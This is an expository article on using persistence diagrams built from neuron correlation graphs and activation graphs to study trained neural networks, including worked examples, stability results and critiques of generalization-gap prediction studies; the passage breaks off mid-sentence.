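# Persistence diagrams and activation graphs in the study of trained neural networks

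## From neurons to graphs to persistence diagrams

Persistent homology is a method from topology, the mathematical study of how shapes are connected. It takes a set of points with distances between them, or a graph with weighted edges, and describes how the pieces join as connections are added from closest to loosest. The result is a persistence diagram, a set of points in the plane. Since about 2017, researchers have computed these diagrams from trained neural networks by turning the networks' neurons into weighted graphs. They have used the diagrams to estimate how well a network will do on new data, flag inputs that activate a network in an unusual way, identify networks with a planted fault, and support claims about what a network has learned.

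A feedforward network is a sequence of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A layer with incoming activations x produces σ(Wx + b), where W is the matrix of weights, b is the vector of biases and σ is the fixed function. The weights and biases are fixed after training, so only the activations change from one input to the next.

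All of these numbers can be inspected, but hardly any of them means much alone. Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019), in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the information relevant to a task may sit in a large group of weakly active neurons, whose combined effect changes the predicted class though none stands out. Anyone who looks only at the strongest activations will miss such a group. Looking at neurons in pairs doesn't help much either, since a thousand neurons make 499,500 pairs. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*, criticize rival methods, saying that the best entries in a 2020 competition on predicting how networks generalize either examined layers separately, and so lost any structure that runs across the network, or ignored structure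 altogether. Researchers hope persistence diagrams can provide what Gebhart and Schrater (2017), in *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, called a "global network summary".

Two quite different graphs go into these summaries.

### The correlation graph

Take a fixed set of inputs, say 2,000 images, run them all through the network, and write down what each neuron puts out for each image. Every neuron now has a list of 2,000 numbers, its activation vector. The Pearson correlation of two such lists is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how nearly one is a straight-line function of the other. The correlation graph has the neurons as vertices, an edge between every two of them, and on each edge the correlation distance

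d = 1 − |corr|.

Two neurons are close if their activations rise and fall together, or if they move in exact opposition, because the distance uses the absolute value of the correlation. For example, if three neurons have activations (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 4, 6) and (3, 2, 1, 0) on the same four inputs, the distance between any two of them is zero. The distance depends on the pattern of the activations, not their size.

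Ballester and colleagues call this the functional graph and use only the non-input neurons as vertices. They also drop every neuron whose activation never varies over the dataset. They argue that such a neuron acts like an extra bias, and computing its correlation with any other neuron would involve dividing by zero. Corneanu and colleagues had used the same correlations between neurons in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* (2020). *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) likens the network built from a matrix of neuron correlations to the brain's functional connectome, a map of which parts of the brain are active together.

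Strictly speaking, d is not a distance. It can be zero for two different neurons, as above, and it can violate the triangle inequality, since a detour can be shorter than the direct route. Suppose neuron B has correlation 0.7 with both A and C, while A and C are uncorrelated. Then going from A to C through B gives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while the direct route gives 1. Ballester and colleagues show that this is not a problem, because the construction that follows needs only a number for each pair. Replacing d by the square root of 1 − corr² also restores the triangle inequality and keeps the pairs in the same order, so the same pieces join in the same sequence, but at different values.

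### The activation graph

The second graph follows the network's wiring and needs just one input. Its vertices are again neurons, but an edge runs only between neurons in consecutive layers, where the network has a connection. Lacombe, Ike and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Uncertainty*, give the edge from neuron i to neuron j of the next layer the weight

|W(i, j) · x(i)|,

which is the absolute value of the connection's weight times the activation coming in. It measures how hard this particular input drives this particular connection. (Here each row of W belongs to a sending neuron. Many papers write the table the other way round, with W(j, i) for the same number.) The bias appears nowhere in the formula and makes itself felt only through the activations of later layers. A neuron that ReLU has set to zero gives weight zero to all its outgoing edges at once.

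Gebhart and colleagues use the absolute value because they reason that strong suppression matters as much to a classification as strong excitation, and that only values near zero are negligible. They contrast this "induced" graph with a static one, which has weights on its edges but doesn't use an input, so it is the same whatever the network is shown. Convolutional layers, common in image networks, slide a small filter of weights across the picture. To include these layers in the graph, Gebhart and colleagues write the sliding filter out as one large table of weights, mostly zeros, and then proceed as before.

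They build one graph for the whole network. This takes a lot of computation, since each new input requires a new diagram over every connection. Goibert and colleagues, in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022), object that the computation required limited the 2017 version of the method to convolutional networks of three or four layers. The 2019 paper used a larger network, a variant of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet, but it is still small by later standards. Lacombe and colleagues instead build a small graph for each pair of consecutive layers, so each input yields a sequence of graphs.

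The correlation graph and the activation graph are both built from activations and have neurons as vertices, but their edges and weights differ. The correlation graph joins any two neurons, including neurons in the same layer or at opposite ends of the network. Computing it requires more than one input, because correlation is undefined when each neuron has only one recorded activation. If every activation of a neuron doubled, its correlation distances to other neurons would stay the same, but the weights on its outgoing edges in every activation graph would double.

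### Inputs as points

Other studies treat the inputs as the points. If the activations are laid out in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron, the correlation graph compares columns, while an activation graph uses a single row along with the weights. These studies instead compare rows to find which inputs produce similar activations across a layer. *HOLE* (2025) does this to follow how a network groups and separates the classes, so it tracks only how clusters form and merge. Naitzat and colleagues did something similar in 2020 when they traced how the shape of one class of data changes from layer to layer.

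The mathematics from here on is the same for rows and columns, and the survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) covers both. However, a cluster of rows is a group of inputs that the network responds to similarly, while a cluster of columns is a group of neurons that vary together, so a result about one does not justify a claim about the other.

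### Thresholds, components and loops

A correlation graph on a thousand neurons has about half a million edge weights. One way to simplify it is to keep only the edges that pass a chosen cut-off. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* does this with a fixed correlation threshold. The resulting graph depends on the cut-off, and nothing in the network determines the right value. Persistent homology avoids having to choose one by using every cut-off in turn.

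At threshold zero, the graph has all the neurons and no edges. As the threshold r rises, each edge appears when r reaches its distance. Edges are never removed, so each graph contains all the earlier ones, and mathematicians call this nested sequence a filtration. A connected component is a group of neurons in which any neuron can be reached from any other along edges. Each new edge either joins two components, which reduces the number of components by one, or links two neurons already in the same component, which closes a loop.

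Many such loops are uninteresting. If three neurons all correlate strongly with one another, their edges form a triangle, but this reflects a tight group, not a real hole. The Vietoris–Rips complex fills in such triangles so that they don't count as holes. At threshold r, it contains every set of vertices whose pairwise distances are all at most r. Two such vertices give an edge, three give a filled-in triangle, four give a solid tetrahedron, and so on. A loop counts as a hole only while no combination of filled triangles covers it.

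Each component and each loop appears at one threshold, called its birth, and usually disappears at another, called its death. A component dies when it merges into another, and a loop dies when triangles fill it. The persistence diagram plots each of these features as a point (birth, death), and the difference between the two values is the feature's lifetime. Points for components make up dimension 0 of the diagram, and points for loops make up dimension 1.

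If three neurons A, B and C have absolute correlations of 0.9 between A and B, 0.6 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C, then the distances are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 respectively.

- At r = 0 there are three components, each a single neuron.
- At r = 0.1 the edge AB arrives and two components remain.
- At r = 0.4 the edge BC arrives and everything is in one piece.
- At r = 0.5 the edge AC arrives. It would close a loop, but all three distances are now within the threshold, so the filled triangle arrives at the same moment.

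Dimension 0 of the diagram has the points (0, 0.1) and (0, 0.4), plus a component that never dies, which authors either place at infinity or leave out. Dimension 1 is empty because three neurons cannot produce a loop in this construction.

Four neurons can enclose a hole. Suppose A, B, C and D form a ring in which each neuron has an absolute correlation of 0.5 with its two neighbours and 0.1 with the neuron opposite. The four sides of the ring appear at r = 0.5 and enclose a hole. The diagonals appear only at r = 0.9, when triangles fill the hole. The diagram therefore gets a point (0.5, 0.9) in dimension 1, with lifetime 0.4. Each neuron in such a ring behaves somewhat like its neighbours but has little in common with those on the opposite side. Zhang and Lin named such features "functional loops" in 2024, according to *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025).

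### The same steps on an activation graph

In an activation graph, a large edge weight means a strong connection, so the filtration has to run from high weights to low. Gebhart and Schrater therefore reversed the usual order and added the strongest edges first. The rest of the construction is the same, except that birth values are now larger than death values, so a lifetime is birth minus death.

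In a small example, two neurons a₁ and a₂ feed two neurons b₁ and b₂ through the weights W = [[0.5, −1], [3, 0.2]]. The first row holds the weights leaving a₁, and the second holds those leaving a₂. One input produces the incoming activations x = (2, 1), and another produces x = (2, 0.1).

| Connection | Weight in W | Edge weight for x = (2, 1) | Edge weight for x = (2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ to b₁ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
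| a₁ to b₂ | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| a₂ to b₁ | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |
| a₂ to b₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

For the first input, the edge of weight 3 is added first and joins a₂ to b₁. The edge of weight 2 then joins a₁ to b₂. The edge of weight 1 links the two pairs, so all four neurons are in one component. The last edge, of weight 0.2, connects neurons that are already in the same component. The three edges that merged components form a maximum spanning tree, the loop-free set of edges that connects all the vertices with the greatest total weight. This always happens, by a theorem covered in the next section. Lacombe and colleagues take the weights on this tree as the diagram, which here is {3, 2, 1}.

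For the second input, the order changes. The edges of weight 2 and 1 are added first and connect a₁, b₁ and b₂, and a₂ joins last, at 0.3. The diagram is {2, 1, 0.3}, so a drop in one incoming activation has changed every entry.

To compare the two diagrams, Lacombe and colleagues sort each list, pair the entries in order, and take the square root of the mean squared difference. For these lists that is √((1² + 1² + 0.7²)/3), or about 0.91. Pairing by rank can match values from different connections, as it does here with the 3 on the connection from a₂ to b₁ and the 2 on the connection from a₁ to b₂.

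When the leftover edge arrives at 0.2, it closes a loop that runs a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and back to a₁. A graph between two layers can therefore contain loops. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) restricts its diagrams to components on the mistaken ground that it cannot. Such a graph cannot contain a triangle, because two of the three corners would have to lie in the same layer, and no edges run within a layer. With no triangles to fill them, loops appear but never die, so the death times in dimension 1 carry no information. This is a better reason for leaving loops out. Gebhart and Schrater had noticed in 2017 that all their loops shared one death time. They set dimension 1 aside partly for that reason and partly because they found it hard to say what such a loop would mean for the network.

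Papers differ on when a neuron enters the graph. In the computation above, all four neurons are present from the start, so every component has the same birth and only the deaths matter. Gebhart and colleagues instead add each neuron together with its first edge. For x = (2, 1), one component is then born at 3, when a₂ and b₁ arrive, and another at 2, when a₁ and b₂ arrive. The younger component dies at 1, so the diagram has one finite point, (2, 1), and one component that survives to the end, instead of the three numbers 3, 2 and 1. Both are legitimate diagrams of the same graph, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking which rule each paper used.

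### Where the method came from

Herbert Edelsbrunner, David Letscher and Afra Zomorodian introduced persistent homology in 2002, although a related tool, the size function, was in use by the early 1990s. Its use on neural network activations is much more recent. Gebhart and Schrater's paper, posted in November 2017, aimed to detect adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Later work on single inputs builds on their graph, the activation graph. For instance, Yeh and Yang apply it to Bayesian networks, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, and measure how much an input's persistence diagram varies across different draws of the weights. Rieck and colleagues studied the static graph layer by layer in 2019.

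Work on correlation graphs began in 2019 with Corneanu and colleagues, who studied the generalization gap, which is a network's accuracy on its training data minus its accuracy on test data. (The survey by Ballester and colleagues subtracts in the opposite order, so its gaps are normally negative.) In 2021 Zheng and colleagues applied the same kind of graph to trojaned networks, which an attacker has trained to misbehave whenever the input contains a planted trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image.

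## What a diagram keeps and what it discards: the mathematical results

A correlation graph on 1,000 neurons has 499,500 distances. Dimension 0 of its persistence diagram has 999 finite points, all with birth zero, so it keeps 999 numbers. These numbers are the edge weights of a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the neurons at the least total weight.

### Components and spanning trees

A death in dimension 0 happens only when a newly added edge merges two components, and the edge's weight is the death time. Merging n components into one takes exactly n − 1 such edges. These edges cannot contain a loop, because the edge that completed it would have joined two neurons that were already connected. The merging edges therefore form a spanning tree.

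The tree has the least possible weight because of an exchange argument, which *Topological Residual Asymmetry for Bivariate Causal Direction* (2026) sets out. Split the neurons into two groups in any way and find the shortest edge between the groups. If a spanning tree lacks that edge, adding it closes a loop, and the loop must cross between the groups a second time along a longer edge. Removing the longer edge leaves a spanning tree with a smaller total, so the original tree was not minimal. Every merging edge is the shortest one leading out of some component at that moment, and therefore belongs to the minimum tree. (If some distances are equal there may be several minimum trees, but they all have the same list of weights.)

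*Persistence landscape velocity* (2026) points out that the result holds for any connected graph with positive weights, even if some pairs of neurons have no edge between them, provided that all vertices are present from the start. Running the filtration from high weights to low gives the maximum spanning tree that Lacombe and colleagues use for activation graphs.

Statisticians call this procedure single-linkage clustering. It starts with every item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their closest members. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) concludes that persistent homology generalizes clustering. Dimension 0 of a correlation graph's diagram thus lists the distances at which clusters of neurons merge, but not which neurons each cluster contains.

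Single linkage is known to put very different items in one cluster when a chain of small steps connects them. Let a and b be two uncorrelated quantities with variance 1, and let ten neurons output cos θ · a + sin θ · b for θ = 0°, 10°, 20°, …, 90°. The correlation between any two of them is the cosine of the difference between their angles. Each neuron is 1 − cos 10° ≈ 0.015 away from the next, so all nine deaths are about 0.015. Ten neurons with every pair that same distance apart would give the same list of deaths, but in this chain the first neuron outputs a and the last outputs b, which are uncorrelated.

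Ballester and colleagues infer from high spanning-tree weights that the neurons are weakly correlated overall. This inference is sound because any two neurons are at least as far apart as the longest edge on the tree path between them. But low weights do not imply that most neurons are strongly correlated, as the chain shows.

### A loop from four neurons

Now let four neurons output a, (a + b)/√2, b and (b − a)/√2. (A ReLU neuron cannot output negative numbers, but adding a large enough constant to each output fixes that without changing any correlation.) If the neurons are placed in a ring in this order, each has an absolute correlation of 1/√2, or 0.707, with its two neighbours and 0 with the neuron opposite. The four sides of the ring therefore appear at 0.293, and the diagonals and filled triangles appear at 1. Dimension 1 of the diagram has one point, (0.293, 1).

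The loop exists because correlation distance ignores sign. Turning from a through b to −a is only half a turn, but the path closes because −a is at distance zero from a. *A Correlation-Based Distance* describes the distance as naturally defined on projective space, where a vector and its negative are the same point. With the signed distance 1 − corr, the same four neurons would form a chain with two distant ends, and the diagram would have no points in dimension 1.

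Ballester and colleagues read such a ring as a group of neurons that have learned similar features, a feature being some property of the input that a network picks out. They suggest that longer lifetimes may go with a larger number of different features, and later deaths with greater expressive power. The example gives reason for caution, since spreading other numbers of neurons evenly over the same half turn changes the loop a great deal:

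| Neurons | Angle between neighbours | Birth | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60° | no loop | no loop |
| 4 | 45° | 0.293 | 1 |
| 5 | 36° | 0.191 | 0.691 |
| 18 | 10° | 0.015 | 0.5 |

All four rows contain the same two quantities, a and b, but differ in how densely the neurons sample the mixtures between them. Conversely, a hundred uncorrelated features with one neuron each would produce no loop, because every edge and every triangle would appear at the same value, 1.

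The loop also does not identify a and b as the features. The mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 are also uncorrelated with variance 1, and starting from them gives the same four neurons up to sign. A loop does show that partial similarity runs in a ring that no chain of strongly correlated triples fills in. Determining whether anything in the ring corresponds to a wheel or a face requires examining a and b themselves. In a larger network, more than one ring of neurons can represent the same loop.

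### Two strong correlations force a third

No activations can produce a much tighter ring of four neurons, with neighbours correlated at 0.9 and opposites uncorrelated. A correlation is the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors after each vector's mean has been subtracted, and angles obey the triangle inequality. Dubrovskiy (2022), in *Quasi-triangle inequality for absolute correlation distance*, uses this fact to work out how close two neurons must be when both are close to a third. If A and B have correlation c, and so do B and C, then the correlation of A and C is at least 2c² − 1, which is 0.62 for c = 0.9. A and C can be uncorrelated only if c is at most about 0.707, so the ring above is as tight as a four-neuron ring with uncorrelated opposites can be.

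For a ring of four neurons A, B, C and D, a stricter limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose that all neighbours have absolute correlations of at least c, where c is above 0.707. Reversing the sign of some neurons, which changes no distance, then makes all four of these correlations positive. Scale each neuron to variance 1. The covariance of A + C with B + D is the sum of the four correlations, so it is at least 4c. It is also no larger than the product of the two standard deviations:

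4c ≤ √(2 + 2 corr(A, C)) · √(2 + 2 corr(B, D)).

At least one of the two opposite pairs must therefore have a correlation of 2c − 1 or more. In terms of distance, a four-neuron loop born before 0.293 dies no later than twice its birth. If neighbours are correlated at 0.9, the loop is born at 0.1 and dies by 0.2. Larger rings, such as the 18-neuron ring, can last longer relative to their birth because many small angles between neighbours add up.

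The same angles explain why correlation distance breaks the triangle inequality. For small angles, 1 − cos θ is close to θ²/2, so halving an angle divides the distance by four, and two half-steps add up to about half the direct distance. Dubrovskiy proved that the direct distance is at most twice the total distance through any intermediate point, and no smaller factor works in every case. The alternative √(1 − corr²) equals sin θ, which is concave from 0 to π. Van Dongen and Enright (2012) proved that this alternative satisfies the triangle inequality in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*.

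Switching to this version keeps the order of the edges but can change births and deaths substantially. The four-neuron loop moves from (0.293, 1) to (0.707, 1), so its lifetime drops from 0.707 to 0.293. Violating the triangle inequality does little harm, but anyone comparing lifetimes from two papers has to check that both used the same distance.

### Stability

Correlations computed from a finite set of inputs contain errors. The stability theorem of Cohen-Steiner and colleagues, which *Through the Grapevine* (2025) restates, guarantees that small errors change a diagram only slightly. If every distance changes by at most ε, then the points of the old and new diagrams can be paired so that no birth or death differs by more than ε. Any unpaired point has a lifetime of at most 2ε. The bottleneck distance between the two diagrams is the smallest ε for which such a pairing exists.

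This holds because everything in the first complex at threshold r is also in the second at r + ε, and vice versa, so a feature cannot appear or vanish much earlier or later. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove a version for Vietoris–Rips complexes and note that their proofs never use the triangle inequality. The distance only has to be symmetric, with no neuron further from itself than from another, and correlation distance meets both conditions.

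A persistence summary can be unstable even when the diagram is stable. The average death in dimension 0 is stable because the number of points is fixed and each sorted death moves by at most ε. In dimension 1 the number of points can change, so the average can jump. For example, a diagram whose only loop is (0.293, 1) has an average death of 1. If an error of 0.005 creates an extra loop at (0.30, 0.31), the average drops to 0.655. Ballester and colleagues use averages of this kind, so the theorem does not cover their dimension-1 summaries.

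Lacombe and colleagues bound, layer by layer, how far an activation graph's diagram can move when the input changes. In each layer they find the receiving neuron whose incoming weights have the largest total absolute value. That total limits how much the layer can magnify a change in its incoming activations, and the product of the totals limits how far a later diagram can move. If three successive layers each had a total of 10, the bound would allow a change to grow by a factor of 1,000, which is a weak guarantee. Lacombe and colleagues don't regard this as a defect, since their method depends on telling inputs apart.

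### How large the sampling error can be

Ballester and colleagues put 3,000 neurons in each graph and compute the correlations between them from 2,000 inputs. They justify sampling the inputs by the law of large numbers, because each measured correlation approaches its true value as the sample grows. This is correct for any one pair of neurons, but the stability theorem depends on the largest error over all pairs.

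If two neurons are uncorrelated, their measured correlation has a standard error of 1/√1999, or about 0.022. Three thousand neurons make 4,498,500 pairs. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest error among that many pairs is a little more than five standard errors, so it may be near 0.12. With ε = 0.12, the theorem guarantees the survival only of loops with lifetimes above 0.24. The four-neuron loop has a lifetime well above that, but a loop with a lifetime of 0.1 could be an artefact of the sample.

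This is a worst case. When the true correlation is 0.9, the standard error is only about 0.004, so early deaths are much more reliable than late ones. Late deaths are also biased downward. A neuron unrelated to the other 2,999 should join the rest at distance 1, but its largest chance correlation will be about 0.08, so it joins near 0.92.

Correlations between rarely active neurons can have larger errors. Take two unrelated neurons, each of which outputs a fixed positive value on 20 of the 2,000 inputs and zero on the others. In about one such pair in a thousand, both neurons will be active on three or more of the same inputs, which produces a correlation of at least 0.14. For neurons with normally distributed errors, using all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, would reduce the largest error to about 0.023.

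### Different graphs with the same diagram

Stability guarantees that similar graphs have similar diagrams, but dissimilar graphs can also have the same diagram. In the earlier example of three neurons, the distances were 0.1 between A and B, 0.4 between B and C, and 0.5 between A and C. The diagram would be the same if the distance between A and C were anything from 0.4 to 0.81, the maximum that the other two correlations permit. *Inverse Problems in Topological Persistence* (2018) gives a similar family of triangles in the plane.

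Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024), in *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, measured how much information persistence diagrams lose about points in Euclidean space. A set of n points in d dimensions has nd coordinates, and for a typical set, each distinct non-zero birth or death in the diagrams removes at most one degree of freedom. But if the distances that appear as births and deaths form a suitably rigid framework, the diagrams of all dimensions together determine the points up to rotation, reflection and translation. The dimension-0 diagram alone supplies only n − 1 numbers, too few to determine even a triangle. The theorems do not cover correlation distance, so for neurons they are only a guide.

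The diagram always loses some information about the graph. It has no neuron labels, so swapping neurons leaves it unchanged, and a tight cluster in the first layer looks the same as one in the last. The sign of each correlation is also lost, because the distance between neurons uses the correlation's absolute value.

The graph itself omits other information. Pearson correlation measures only straight-line dependence. If one neuron outputs 0, 1 and 2 on three inputs and another outputs 1, 0 and 1, the first determines the second, but their correlation is zero and their distance is 1. Correlation is also symmetric, so it cannot distinguish one neuron driving another from two neurons sharing a common cause.

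Turner (2016), in *Rips filtrations for quasi-metric spaces and asymmetric functions with stability results*, constructs stable diagrams that preserve direction. These diagrams cannot recover direction from correlations, which have none. One of the constructions merges two vertices only when directed paths run both ways between them. That never happens in a feedforward network's activation graph, so every neuron would remain a separate component.

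### Rescaling a neuron

In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's output. Since ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), the neuron's activation becomes c times as large on every input, and the next layer receives the same input as before. The correlations between neurons' activations also stay the same, so the correlation graph doesn't change.

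The activation graph changes because the rescaling multiplies the weight of each edge into the neuron by c. Each edge out of the neuron keeps its weight, because the larger activation and the smaller connection weight cancel. In the two-by-two layer from the previous section, the input with activations (2, 1) had the diagram {3, 2, 1}. Rescaling b₁ by c = 10 turns the edge weights 1 and 3 into 10 and 30, and the diagram becomes {30, 10, 2}. The two diagrams are 16.3 apart by the distance that Lacombe and colleagues use, although the input is the same and the network still gives the same output.

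Comparing activation graphs between networks is therefore unreliable unless the weights are put on a common scale. Comparing inputs within one network is more reliable because they share the same weights, but the arbitrary scale still determines which neurons count most. The diagrams for the inputs (2, 1) and (2, 0.1) were 0.91 apart before the rescaling. After it, they are {30, 10, 2} and {10, 3, 2}, which are 12.2 apart.

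### The cost of computing loops

Computing persistence in dimension 0 is fast because finding a spanning tree takes time nearly proportional to the number of edges, though in a correlation graph that number grows with the square of the number of neurons. Lacombe and colleagues timed a layer with 784 incoming and 512 outgoing neurons, which has about 400,000 edges. Extracting the tree on a laptop processor took about 0.03 seconds, and loading the weights into Gudhi, the topology library they used, took up to 0.9 seconds.

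Computing persistence in dimension 1 requires triangles, and 3,000 neurons form about 4.5 billion of them. The standard algorithm's running time can grow with the cube of the number of pieces in the complex. In the worst case, it therefore grows with the ninth power of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons could multiply it by 512. Faster matrix methods lower the exponent from nine to about seven. Some papers, such as *Computation of degree-1 persistent homology on larger point-clouds using the Reduced Vietoris-Rips* (2023), attempt to shrink the complex first.

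Ballester and colleagues put the practical limit of the computation at a few thousand neurons. VGG16, an image classifier from 2014, has about 8,000 in its fully connected layers alone. They estimate that the computation can include less than 1% of the neurons in a modern network, so they draw repeated samples that favour strongly active neurons.

Leaving out neurons is a different kind of error from mismeasuring correlations. The theorem of Chazal and colleagues allows the two graphs to have different vertices, but its guarantee is useful only if, for each omitted neuron, some sampled neuron has nearly the same distances to all the others. A 1% sample may not meet this condition, and checking would require computing the distances that sampling was meant to avoid.

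## Correlation graphs and generalization: observations across trained networks

Researchers normally measure a network's generalization gap by running it on test data not used in training. But anyone who keeps adjusting a network until it does well on the same test data fits it to that data, and the measured gap is then too small. A third party can keep a test set secret, but collecting and renewing one is expensive. Researchers can build a correlation graph from training inputs alone, so if its persistence diagram were closely associated with the gap, they could estimate how a network will do on new data without holding any data back.

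The first studies of this idea were observational. Researchers computed persistence diagrams from trained networks and looked for an association with the generalization gap, but they did not alter the correlations to see whether the gap would change.

### One network during training

In *What does it mean to learn in deep networks?*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019) recomputed the correlation graph of LeNet, an early network for recognizing handwritten digits, after different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data). They counted the graph's loops at every density (the share of all possible edges that it contains). Epochs can be compared at the same density because their graphs then have the same number of edges, so any difference in loops comes from how the edges are arranged rather than from the overall strength of the correlations.

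The number of loops alive at each stage of a filtration is called a Betti curve. It starts at zero, because a few edges rarely close a loop, and it returns to zero once triangles fill everything, so it has a peak somewhere in between. In the first epochs LeNet's peak lay at a correlation below 0.5. By epoch 8 it had moved to 0.738. It then slipped back, to 0.735 at epoch 20, 0.732 at epoch 30, 0.721 at epoch 40 and 0.702 at epoch 50. (The paper's supplement labels these numbers as densities, but they rise while the density at the peak falls, as correlation thresholds would.)

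The network first developed loops among strongly correlated neurons, in a sparse graph, but later had the most loops at weaker correlations. Corneanu and colleagues take this later shift as a sign that the network has begun to memorize its training images. They propose to stop training when the peak falls by more than a small tolerance from one epoch to the next. They saw the same pattern in VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, where the peak reached its lowest density at epoch 80 and then moved back slightly. Test accuracy also declined a little after epoch 80, while training accuracy kept rising.

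This is suggestive, but it comes from two networks with one turning point each, and many quantities change direction at some stage of training. The stopping rule is also sensitive to its tolerance. LeNet's peak fell by an average of 0.00025 per epoch between epochs 8 and 20, and by 0.0019 per epoch between epochs 40 and 50. If the decline were smooth, a tolerance of 0.0002 would stop training before epoch 20 and a tolerance of 0.0015 only after epoch 30. *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set* lists a version with no tolerance, which stops training the first time the peak moves toward a denser graph. The stability theorem doesn't guarantee that the peak's position is stable, because a tiny change in the correlations can shift the maximum from one part of a flat curve to another.

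### Estimating the gap from lifetimes

The same group then went from single networks to many. In *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, they used one vertex for each convolutional filter, with the filter's average output over the picture as its activation. This keeps the graph below about 10,000 vertices. For the C loops in the diagram, with births b and deaths d, they computed the average life and the average midlife:

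λ = (1/C) Σ (d − b), μ = (1/C) Σ (d + b)/2.

The paper models the gap between training and test performance as c₁λ + c₂μ + c₃, then subtracts this estimate from the training performance to predict performance on new data. The method still requires test data, because the three constants have to be fitted to the measured gaps of other networks.

The study covered three kinds of task:

- For object recognition, the group used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the house-number photographs of SVHN, and about 120,000 images from ImageNet. They trained six networks, from one with two convolutional layers to VGG16.
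- For recognizing movements of facial muscles, they used three collections of face images.
- For segmentation, in which the network labels every pixel, they used the Pascal-VOC and Cityscapes collections.

To obtain a wide range of gaps, they varied the learning rate and trained each network on 100%, 50% or 30% of the available data. They kept only networks that scored above 50% and left out those with extreme gaps.

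Life had an average correlation of −0.76 with the gap, and midlife had one of 0.82. Networks with longer-lived loops that formed among more strongly correlated filters tended to have smaller gaps. The group then left out one trained network at a time, fitted the constants to the rest and predicted the one left out. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Task | Life alone | Midlife alone | Both |
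|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 11.86 | 9.89 | 8.45 |
| Facial movements | 6.62 | 4.90 | 5.52 |
| Segmentation | 5.43 | 7.07 | 4.60 |

(For midlife alone on faces the paper prints 3.83, but the two networks behind that average have errors of 4.02 and 5.78.)

The method is far less accurate than computing the error with a labelled test set, although the paper concludes that the two are equally accurate. If a network's true accuracy is 50%, where sampling error is largest, its accuracy on 25 random labelled images will be off by about 8 points on average. That is slightly less than the diagram's average error on object recognition. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the average error would be about 0.4 points.

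Leaving out one network at a time is also an easy test. The study trained each network repeatedly on overlapping portions of the data, so the fit usually includes networks closely related to the one left out. Leaving out a whole dataset is harder, and raises the average error from 7.2 to 10.5 points for the four object-recognition networks that went through both tests. The largest error is 22.46 points, for a network with four convolutional layers when CIFAR-100 is left out. On faces, the average error stays at 5.3 points.

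One would expect this pattern on objects if the diagram partly identifies the dataset. Networks tend to have larger gaps on CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, than on house numbers. If the two datasets also produce different diagrams, then life and midlife will correlate with the gap even if they are useless for comparing two networks trained on the same data. The paper's tables compare life, midlife and the combination only with one another, not with a guess of the average gap for each dataset. The held-out data also had some influence on training, since the training procedure lowered the learning rate whenever performance on that data stopped improving.

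### Networks from a competition

Ballester and colleagues avoided mixing datasets by studying families of networks that share a dataset within each family. They took the families from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The organizers supplied eight groups of trained networks, and the teams devised measures that use a network and its training data to estimate how well the network generalizes.

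Of the three winning teams, Interpex measured how tightly a network's internal representations cluster by class. Always Generalize tested how well the network performs on altered versions of its training images. BrAIn measured properties of a graph built from internal representations. None of the three used a theoretical bound on the generalization gap.

Ballester and colleagues used two of the eight groups. One contains 96 networks similar to VGG, trained on CIFAR-10, with two to six convolutional layers and two to six fully connected layers. The other contains 54 "network in network" models trained on SVHN, in which very small networks replace simple convolutional filters.

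They recorded activations on 2,000 training images and then sampled 3,000 neurons for the graph. A neuron's score is the number of images on which it had the largest activation in the whole network, and its chance of being drawn is proportional to that score. The neurons that never came first share one extra unit of score between them, so that none has a probability of zero.

Under this rule, different samples from one network share a fixed set of neurons, those that come first on some image. There are at most 2,000 of them, because there are only 2,000 images. Each is at least as likely to be drawn as all the never-first neurons together, and no neuron is drawn twice, so practically every sample contains the whole set. The rest of the sample, at least 1,000 neurons, is drawn uniformly from the others.

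The rule also brings back a dependence on scale that correlation had removed. Scaling up a ReLU neuron's activation and shrinking its outgoing weights to match leaves the full correlation graph unchanged. But the neuron will rank first on more images and may enter the core, which can change the diagram of the sampled graph.

Ballester and colleagues drew 20 samples per network and computed a diagram in dimensions 0 and 1 for each. They turned every diagram into persistence summaries and merged the 20 values of each summary by bootstrapping, which means drawing 20 values at random with replacement, 1,000 times over. They tested eleven combinations of summaries, each in dimension 0, in dimension 1 and in both together, which makes 33 candidates. The summaries were:

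- the averages of births and deaths, in some cases with their standard deviations
- the averages of lives and midlives
- the ten longest lives
- persistence entropy, which measures how evenly total lifetime is spread over the points
- the coefficients of a polynomial built from the points

Some of the combinations added squares or logarithms.

For each candidate they split the networks into two equal halves, fitted a linear regression on one half, tested it on the other, and then swapped the halves. Five such splits give ten scores. The score is

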